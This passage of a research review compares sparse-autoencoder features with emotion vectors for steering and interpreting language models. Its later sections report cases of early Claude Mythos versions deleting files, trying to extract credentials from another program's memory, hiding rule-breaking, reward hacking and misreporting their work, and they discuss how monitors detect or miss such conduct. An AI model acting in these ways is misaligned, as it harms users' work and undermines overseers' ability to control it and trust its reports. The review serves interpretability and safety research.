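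Human listeners distinguished the random features from the other two methods much more clearly. Twenty people rated emotional accuracy from 0 to 5, giving average scores of 3.22 for the selected features, 3.10 for the contrastive direction and 1.82 for the random features. The average scores for naturalness were 3.49, 3.38 and 3.22, in the same order. The study reports no margins of error, and the 0.12 gap in emotional accuracy between the two main methods could easily be noise.

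The choice of features mattered far more than the choice between sparse and contrastive steering. Selecting features by the size of their activations, instead of by how many recordings activated them, cut the similarity for anger from 0.912 to 0.822, which is lower than the score for six random features.

A larger difference appeared under strong steering. The sparse vector caused word errors of 0.57%, compared with 2.86% for the contrastive direction. The contrastive direction also made the model drop 2.05% of words on average and 14.89% in the worst case, while the sparse vector caused no dropped words. This suggests that the sparse vector interferes less with the content of speech. However, the study doesn't give the lengths of the two vectors or the strength of the resulting emotion in this test, so the contrastive direction might have caused more errors only because it steered the model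 more strongly.

The SAE also had some advantages that a general-purpose one would lack. It was trained on 56,000 generated recordings, divided evenly among six emotions and neutral speech. The researchers also tried a dictionary of 10,240 features, but chose one with 4,096 because the larger one spread emotion across more features.

### Removing and inserting emotion features

The experiments in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* test recognition. An intervention succeeds if it changes which of the six emotion words the model chooses. Success on this test doesn't show that the same features would make the model's own writing sound angry or afraid.

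Shu and colleagues first took the emotion features they had selected for their causal effects, set all of an emotion's features at one layer to zero, and counted how many correct answers changed. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed fewer than 20% of those answers at the earliest layer with such features and around 80% at the last layers. Across the models, the maximum effect of ablation was largest for fear and smallest for disgust.

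The next test used activation patching, which copies feature activations from a text about one emotion into a text about another. Fear features were again the most effective. Disgust features were the least effective and often changed the answer to anger. Joy features came second in the ablation test but second to last in the patching test. Removing them usually destroyed a correct answer, but inserting them often failed to produce "joy". A comparison with a contrastive direction should therefore test both removal and insertion.

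In a third experiment, Shu and colleagues ablated an emotion's features at one layer but restored the selected features at the next layer that had any. Restoring them recovered an average of 91% of the lost logit for fear and 65% for disgust, so more of the signal for disgust than for fear seems to pass through something other than the selected features. They did not repeat these three experiments with contrastive directions.

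### Amplifying disgust and surprise

Models recognised disgust and surprise poorly, so Shu and colleagues multiplied the activations of the features for those emotions at one late layer. For disgust, this raised the F1 score from about 0.4 to 0.6, with little effect on most other emotions. The improvement levelled off at a multiplier of about 8.

The layer could matter as much as the multiplier. In Llama 3.1 8B, multiplying the disgust features by 8 raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.62 at layer 27, but lowered it to 0.29 at layer 30.

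Amplifying the surprise features made recognition worse for nearly every emotion. These features are weakly active on many texts about other emotions, so multiplying them can push the score for "surprise" above the score for the correct answer. The effect also depends on the strength of the amplification, so testing only one strength can mislead. In Gemma 2 9B, doubling the features at layer 37 raised F1 for surprise from 0.34 to 0.37, but multiplying them by 8 lowered it to 0.14 and lowered the average F1 for the other emotions from 0.63 to 0.32.

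### Learned multipliers against emotion vectors

Shu and colleagues also compared SAE features with contrastive emotion vectors. In the SAE version, they trained a separate multiplier for each selected feature to maximise accuracy on labelled texts, using 400 examples per emotion. In the contrastive version, they computed each emotion's vector by subtracting the average activation for the other five emotions from the average for that emotion, then trained one scale for each of the six vectors.

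These are averages over the seven models. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the six emotions. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Macro-F1, main data | Macro-F1, EmoEvent | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.60 | 0.41 | 17.3 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.66 | 0.41 | not reported |
| Emotion vectors | 0.66 | 0.48 | 23.2 |
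| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.46 | 17.1 |

On the main data, the SAE features beat the emotion vectors in all seven models. About half of the lead comes from surprise, where the SAE features had an F1 of 0.47 and the emotion vectors 0.35. On EmoEvent, a dataset from outside the training data, the emotion vectors were ahead in five models, level in one and behind in one. On XED, another outside dataset, the SAE features were ahead in at least three models, so the emotion vectors don't always transfer better.

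The SAE method had more freedom to fit the training labels, with about 170 multipliers per model spread over many layers, while the contrastive method had six scales at a single layer. This could explain why the SAE features did better on text like the training text but did not keep that lead on EmoEvent. The feature selection also appears to have used the whole main dataset, including the test texts.

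A fairer comparison would use the same layer and the same number of trained values for both methods. For example, a researcher could train one multiplier for each emotion's whole group of features.

The difference in perplexity probably comes more from the kind of intervention than from the kind of representation. Multiplying an inactive feature has no effect, and emotion features should seldom be active on encyclopedia articles like those in the perplexity test. Adding an emotion vector changes every activation, whatever the text is about. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding the SAE features' decoder directions to every activation, or by multiplying each activation's projection onto the emotion vector.

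The average also hides large differences between models. Emotion vectors barely changed perplexity in the two Gemma 2 models and Llama, where the largest increase was 0.39. In the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, they raised perplexity from 34.3 to 61.5.

Shu and colleagues ran several checks on the SAE multipliers. After they removed texts containing words strongly associated with one label and balanced the emotions, steering still raised macro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.65. When they reworded the question in three new ways, steering helped in six of the seven models. Average scores on four tests of general ability stayed at 0.74. They did not report these checks for the emotion vectors.

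### What emotion vectors changed in Claude

The preference experiment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a baseline for contrastive directions alone. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors could predict which activities Claude preferred, then tested whether the vectors could also change those preferences. They split the 64 activities into two equal groups and steered only on the words describing activities in one group. They applied the steering across the model's middle layers, at a strength of 0.5 times the average activation length.

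Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half its pairings would win 77% of them after a rise of 212 points and 15% after a fall of 303.

The researchers repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The vectors whose readings had correlated most strongly with preference also tended to change it the most when added, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the earlier predictions didn't just reflect something irrelevant that accompanied the preferred activities. However, they chose the 35 vectors to cover both positive and negative correlations with preference, and such a wide spread tends to raise a correlation.

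The experiment also doesn't show how the vectors work. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words "format data into tables" might make Claude less willing to do the task, or it might make Claude read the task as hostile.

To compare SAE features with this baseline, a researcher would steer with the features on the same words at the same strength, then check whether each feature's correlation with preference predicts its steering effect equally well. If the features predicted preferences but could not change them, the correlation between these two measures would be near zero.

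### The dispute over steering with SAEs

Most of the wider argument about SAE steering concerns topics and writing instructions rather than emotions. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found with the AxBench benchmark that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. In AxBench, a language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the target concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any rating gives 0. SAE features scored 0.165, and prompting scored far higher. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, all the methods that steer by adding a direction did rather poorly.

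One reply is that the benchmark used the wrong features. Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers use the output score described earlier to select features. Presa and de Oliveira's steering results suggest that feature selection matters for emotion too.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported much better results on AxBench with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They kept the 50 best matches from the labels they had derived from Stack Exchange tags. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them. On several Stack Exchange forums, the features scored about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still worse than prompting.

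Selecting features by their effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues recommend, made only a modest difference in this experiment, and very sparse SAEs worked about as well as less sparse ones. Better labels and individually chosen strengths may therefore explain more of the improvement.

*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* compares SAE results on new labels with a LoRA figure from AxBench's own concepts. The new labels seem to have been easier, because prompting also improved with them, so the comparison is not like-for-like. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between SAEs and prompting in the concept rating mostly closed, which easier labels alone would not explain.

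The result is also less encouraging for work on emotion because Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 features with the clearest labels, while a researcher studying sadness has to use whatever sadness features the dictionary contains.

In Xie's direct comparison from 2025, neither method did better on all three tasks. For answers in JSON, the contrastive direction succeeded 97.6% of the time and the best single SAE feature 43.9%. For answers in lowercase, they succeeded 95.6% and 92.2% of the time. The SAE features did better on mathematical reasoning.

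Sentiment is closer to emotion, and there groups of SAE features have done well. In a comparison from Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, the SAE vectors combine many features, weighted by their average activations. These are the percentages of successful outputs:

| Steering vector | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 38.5 |
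| Contrastive direction | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 47.6 | 44.8 |
| SAE features with the largest difference in average activation | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| SAE features with the largest difference in how often they fire | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| SAE features that differ in both | 45.1 | 50.0 |
| SAE features with the highest mutual information | 65.6 | 44.4 |

Mutual information measures how strongly a feature's activation and the model's behaviour depend on each other. Every group of SAE features did at least as well as the contrastive direction. But the selection rule that worked best in Llama worked worst in Gemma, and vice versa. A researcher who tried only one rule could conclude either that SAEs are much better than contrastive directions or that they are hardly better.

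Stronger steering might explain some of these differences. In Llama, selecting features by average activation reduced the fluency score to 3.98, compared with 4.37 for the contrastive direction. Selecting them by mutual information gave a higher success rate with a fluency score of 4.26, so stronger steering is less likely to explain that result.

Feature splitting also seems to affect steering. Liu and colleagues found that some low-scoring features had decoder directions similar to those of high-scoring ones. When they replaced part of each group with these neighbours, giving more weight to the closer ones, the sentiment results improved by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points for all four selection rules in both models. The best and worst rules in Llama differed by 20 points, so missing neighbours probably explain only a little of that gap.

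## Reading disagreement in a frontier model

Most of these steering studies used small open models and emotions the researchers chose in advance. Anthropic used emotion vectors and SAE features to investigate Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that sometimes misbehaved, and published the results in the model's system card (a report on its abilities and risks) in April 2026.

The SAE covered a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic derived the emotion vectors from stories, as it had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also used persona vectors and an activation verbaliser, a model that describes activations in words but can invent details. The analyses used several early versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic believes the final version takes destructive actions much less often than those versions did.

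### Calm before a destructive action

When working as a coding agent, early versions of the model sometimes deleted files without being asked or overwrote another developer's work. Anthropic took real sessions, cut each one off just before such an action, and added a vector to the model's activations as it continued. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made the model less likely to stop and reason, and more likely to take the destructive action. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors such as "perfectionist" and "cautious".

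The same pattern appeared without steering. Turns that led to a destructive action had higher readings for positive emotions and lower readings for negative emotions than turns that led to harmless reasoning in similar sessions. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected and tentatively suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think, much as people ruminate when they feel bad.

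In the unsteered comparison, though, one set of turns led to an action and the other to reasoning, so the vectors may predict only that the model is about to act, harmfully or not. Comparing destructive actions with harmless ones would test whether the vectors predict harm specifically. Arousal may also be part of the explanation, along with valence, because "peaceful" and "relaxed" are both low in arousal.

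The steering tests also included SAE features, but all the effects Anthropic describes come from emotion and persona vectors, so it is unclear whether a feature for recklessness, for example, would have had a larger effect.

### Guilt and risky code

Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor the model's training. It flagged a session if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set, then had Claude sort the flagged sessions and discard those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

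In one flagged session, the model had to delete files as part of a code change. A bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model represented the workaround as wrong, and worries that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

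That interpretation may be too strong. According to the online summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the feature fired on terms like "dishonest". It may therefore have responded to moral vocabulary in the model's reasoning, the same problem that Ma and colleagues found with supposed reasoning features. A version of the session with the same plan but no moral words would help settle this, as would a measurement from an emotion vector for guilt, which Anthropic doesn't report for this session.

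The effect of steering with another feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", depended on the steering strength. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change. When the user objected that the model had managed it before, the model searched the system for credentials and tried to extract them from another program's memory. The feature fired intermittently and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

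Strongly amplifying the feature suppressed the search because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Subtracting the feature also suppressed the search, but the model used ordinary methods instead of refusing. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misaligned action more common, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness. A small amount of the feature makes the idea more prominent, and a large amount triggers a refusal. To support this interpretation, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with the emotion vectors. The ten closest vectors were all for negative, high-arousal emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of 0.13.

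A cosine of 0.13 is low, and it means that any one of these vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. It is probably higher than random directions would produce, which is about 0.05 for the best of 171 vectors in a model the width of Gemma 2 27B, but Anthropic gives no baseline from shuffled labels. The ten negative emotions are also not separate pieces of evidence, because vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions. A feature close to "enraged" will usually be close to "hateful" too.

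The geometry is consistent with the feature having a negative connotation, but it doesn't show that the connotation causes the refusals. To test whether it does, a researcher could remove the emotional component from the feature's direction and steer with the rest. If the model still refused at high steering strengths, something else would be responsible, such as the model recognising a forbidden action.

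### Both tools on the same text

Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about the conversation ending. For each answer, Anthropic measured emotion vectors inside the model and had a language model judge the emotion in the text. The two measures had a correlation of 0.46 for valence, 0.45 for depression and only 0.18 for calm.

In some answers, the vectors showed negative emotion that the judge did not find. In one, the model described something like resistance, but not quite distress. The judge scored this answer 1.2 out of 10 for expressed emotion, while the activation of depression concepts was two standard deviations above average.

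Anthropic then examined the SAE features active on answers with strong negative readings. Some concerned acting, fake smiles and hidden struggles. In the published example, these features fired where the model was writing about performing contentment, and Anthropic sees no obvious sign that they reflect anything beyond the text, such as distress the model was hiding.

Anthropic used the emotion vectors to choose which answers to examine, so this analysis can't show how often such features activate when activation along the emotion vectors is low. One would need those cases to find out what the vectors miss.

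The results on task preferences allow a more direct comparison. Anthropic had the model choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 and used its choices to give each task an Elo score. One SAE feature, which fires on intellectual tasks with several parts, correlated with these scores at 0.47. Among the emotion vectors, the strongest positive correlation was 0.50, for "awestruck", and the strongest negative one was −0.61, for "indifferent".

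A feature for a kind of task therefore predicted the model's preferences almost as well as the best positive emotion vector. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Anthropic found the feature while studying tasks the model liked, and the emotion vectors were the best of a large set. Still, the emotion vectors closest to this feature were "stimulated" and "inspired", so a vector that seems to measure inspiration may partly measure whether a task is complex and interesting.

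### Peiris's two hypotheses

Hiranya Peiris, an astrophysicist at Cambridge, raised the same doubt about the emotion vectors in general. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) sets out two hypotheses that both fit the results for Mythos Preview.

According to the functional-emotions hypothesis, the model has representations that work like emotions and cause its behaviour. For example, a representation of desperation would become active when desperation is relevant and make the model more likely to take extreme measures.

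Under the situational-context hypothesis, the model represents the situation itself, including how few options are left, whether anyone is watching, and whether the consequences are reversible. Emotion vectors would correlate with these representations because people describe situations in emotional language, but they would capture only the part that human emotion words express.

An invented example shows how a shadow could produce real steering effects. Suppose the emotion vector for desperation is (1, 0), but a representation of being stuck, (0.6, 0.8), drives the model's behaviour. When that representation is active with a strength of 5, the model's activation is (3, 4), so the desperation reading is 3. Adding 5 × (1, 0) raises the reading for being stuck by 3, so steering with the emotion vector also changes behaviour. But if the model represents hiding something as (0, 1), that representation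 doesn't change the desperation reading, however strongly it is active. Likewise, in a real model, activity along a direction perpendicular to all the emotion vectors wouldn't change any of their readings.

In one of Peiris's main examples, the model had to prove an unprovable inequality. The "desperate" vector rose during the failed attempts, dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case, and spiked when it doubted that this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as the model presented its final proof, which was wrong. Peiris argues that positive emotion makes little sense here, because the model had achieved nothing, and that the readings fit better as a record of the model's changing situation as it went from being stuck to committing to a path to presenting finished work.

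Peiris also notes that negative emotion vectors make destructive actions less likely, which seems to conflict with the finding that desperation and frustration sometimes rise before reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model exploits how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. "Paranoia" and "perfectionist" have the same effect on destructive actions, even though one is an emotion and the other a personality trait. Peiris thinks both may simply put the model in a situation that calls for care.

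Anthropic could test this by using both tools on the same sessions, but Peiris found that it had seldom reported both:

| Behaviour | Emotion vectors | SAE features | Activation verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Yes, with steering | Yes | Yes |
| Features for rule-breaking, such as "unsafe and risky code" | No | Yes, with steering | No |
| Concealment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Task failure followed by reward hacking | Yes, over time | No | No |

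The concealment row covers rare sessions in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid what they had done. Even the top row overstates the overlap, because for destructive actions Anthropic describes SAE features in individual sessions but reports emotion vectors as averages over many sessions, so readers can't compare the two within one session.

Peiris proposes four cross-checks:

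1. Measure the emotion vectors during the concealment sessions.
2. Compute the cosines between the emotion vectors and the features that fired during concealment.
3. Run the SAE on the task-failure sessions, to see whether features for reward hacking fire before, with or after the rise in desperation.
4. Use both tools on simulations of strategic decisions, such as wargames.

### What the cross-checks could show

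If the emotion vectors stayed flat during concealment while deception features were strongly active, Peiris would count this as direct evidence that the structure relevant to safety lies outside the emotion vectors. It would be a reason not to rely on emotion vectors alone to detect concealment. But it wouldn't show that emotion vectors merely reflect other structure when the model does other things, because desperation could cause reward hacking and still play no part in concealment.

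A flat reading can also result from the measurement method. The vectors come from stories and might respond weakly to computer code, and averaging over thousands of tokens could hide a short spike. Before interpreting a flat reading, a researcher would need to show that the same vectors respond in comparable sessions, as the "desperate" vector did during the failed proof.

If the emotion vectors were active during concealment, that wouldn't settle the question either. Peiris writes that the emotion framing would hold if they were active and their readings correlated with the SAE features. But the situational-context hypothesis also predicts a correlation wherever a situation has emotional overtones. Peiris also claims that functional emotions should persist throughout a concealment session. Sofroniew and colleagues don't predict this, since they found that their vectors mostly track the emotion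 relevant to the current phrase.

The geometric check also needs a baseline. A feature can have a low cosine with every emotion vector and still lie largely within the subspace they span. A set of 171 vectors that add up to zero spans at most 170 dimensions. In a model with 5,000 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.18 with its projection onto that subspace. A deception feature with a cosine near 0.18 would be about as related to emotion as a random direction, while one with a cosine of 0.6 would have a substantial emotional component.

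Defenders of functional emotions can answer much of Peiris's existing evidence. The "satisfied" reading on a wrong proof is not very strange, because emotions follow what someone believes, and people are also satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right.

Peiris also cites an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the "desperate" vector. Reward hacking increased, but the model's writing showed no desperation. Peiris argues that real desperation would have shown, but people can act desperately while sounding composed. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance, and such an actor could play a desperate character who speaks calmly. Peiris later describes the result as a change in tone without a change in behaviour, but the model's behaviour changed, as the functional-emotions hypothesis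 predicts, while its tone did not.

Negative emotions prevent destructive actions in some cases and precede reward hacking in others, and this conflict is harder to explain away. Frustration appears in both, so saying that different emotions have different effects does not resolve it. Perhaps frustration makes the model think for longer, which prevents hasty deletions but also gives it time to find elaborate workarounds. Peiris objects that a hypothesis with a separate explanation for each emotion is hard to falsify. That objection is fair unless the hypothesis's defenders make predictions in advance, for example that adding "frustrated" will increase reward hacking and decrease deletions in the same model.

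The two hypotheses may be compatible. People usually feel fear because they judge a situation to be dangerous, and the fear still affects what they do next. So if SAE features for being stuck fired before activation along the "desperate" vector rose, as in the third cross-check, desperation could still be a step between the situation and the hack.

A better test would be to intervene on each separately. In the invented example, removing the component along "stuck", (0.6, 0.8), from the desperation vector (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48). A researcher could rescale this remainder to the original length and steer with it. If reward hacking still increased, desperation would seem to have an effect of its own; if it didn't, being stuck would probably explain the original increase. Deciding which features to remove is difficult, because "running out of options" describes a situation but is also close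 to what desperation means.

### Later system cards

The later cards contain some relevant evidence but don't include Peiris's main cross-checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described much broader monitoring, in which probes for emotions and other concepts ran on every transcript for most of the later training. However, Anthropic interpreted the flagged sessions mainly with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, instead of SAE features.

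One case comes close to what Peiris asked for. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a coding session in which the model used a finished solution it had found in the project's history and didn't mention it in its report to the user. The NLA's descriptions referred to reward hacking and to making the choice look like good engineering practice. So an emotion probe can be active while a model omits something important. But boredom is an odd explanation for that behaviour, and we can't tell from one flagged session how many similar ones the emotion probes missed.

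In two other sessions, the emotion probe and the NLA agreed more closely. The probe for "feeling resigned" flagged a long code-optimisation session, and the NLA repeatedly described tiredness. The probe for "feeling anxious" flagged a session with a furious user, whom the NLA described as abusive although neither side had used such words. The second example fits both of Peiris's hypotheses, since one could call it either anxiety or a representation of being mistreated. Anthropic also warns that NLAs can hallucinate.

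The same card includes an apparent case of a missing feature. Anthropic looked for evidence that the model represented that a grader would score its work. It found signs of this with the NLA and supporting evidence with contrastive vectors, but found none with the SAEs. Anthropic suspects that the SAEs lacked the right features or that its method of interpreting features was inadequate, because the concept combines several ideas. The SAEs might lack features for some emotions for the same reason.

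Methods can also give different results for concepts other than emotion. Anthropic used contrastive probes, the NLA and follow-up questions to measure whether the model suspected it was being tested, and the three measures correlated only weakly.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again used an NLA to analyze the model's internals. In one session, the model claimed to have tested two strategies for a computer game, and the NLA described it as inventing the experiment. Emotion readings from sessions like that one would help to test Peiris's argument, but the analysis doesn't include any. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the welfare assessment for the next version contained few surprises.

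### A short guide to disagreements

When an emotion vector and an SAE feature disagree, it makes sense to check for technical problems before concluding that they represent different things.

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer or model version | Cosines are near chance for every emotion | Recompute the vector at the SAE's layer, in the version the SAE was trained on |
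| Poor direction | The vector changes with the choice of stories, or fails on other kinds of text | Compare vectors from two halves of the stories, then test on text like the sessions being studied |
| Missing feature | The vector predicts behaviour, but no feature or group of features does | Test whether the SAE's reconstruction error predicts it |
| Splitting | Several features each match part of the vector | Test whether their combined contributions match it on new text |
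| Different content | Both readings are reliable but respond to different passages | Write passages that contain one concept without the other, and steer with each |

If an emotion vector for guilt had stayed flat while the guilt feature fired in the session where the model emptied files it couldn't delete, the model version would be worth checking first, because Anthropic trained its SAE on one snapshot and studied several. The vector might also fail to respond to guilt over code if the stories used to build it were about betrayed friends. A session in which the model apologises for breaking a user's program would test that. If the feature covered only one kind of guilt, other guilt features might be active on other passages, and the vector might respond more strongly there.

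If none of these explained the gap, the feature might represent the judgement that an action is wrong, while the vector represents feeling bad about it. To test this, a researcher could write some passages in which a character knowingly breaks a rule without remorse, and others in which a character feels guilty for surviving an accident that was nobody's fault. If the feature responded only to the rule-breaking passages and the vector only to the survivor passages, the two methods would be measuring different things.
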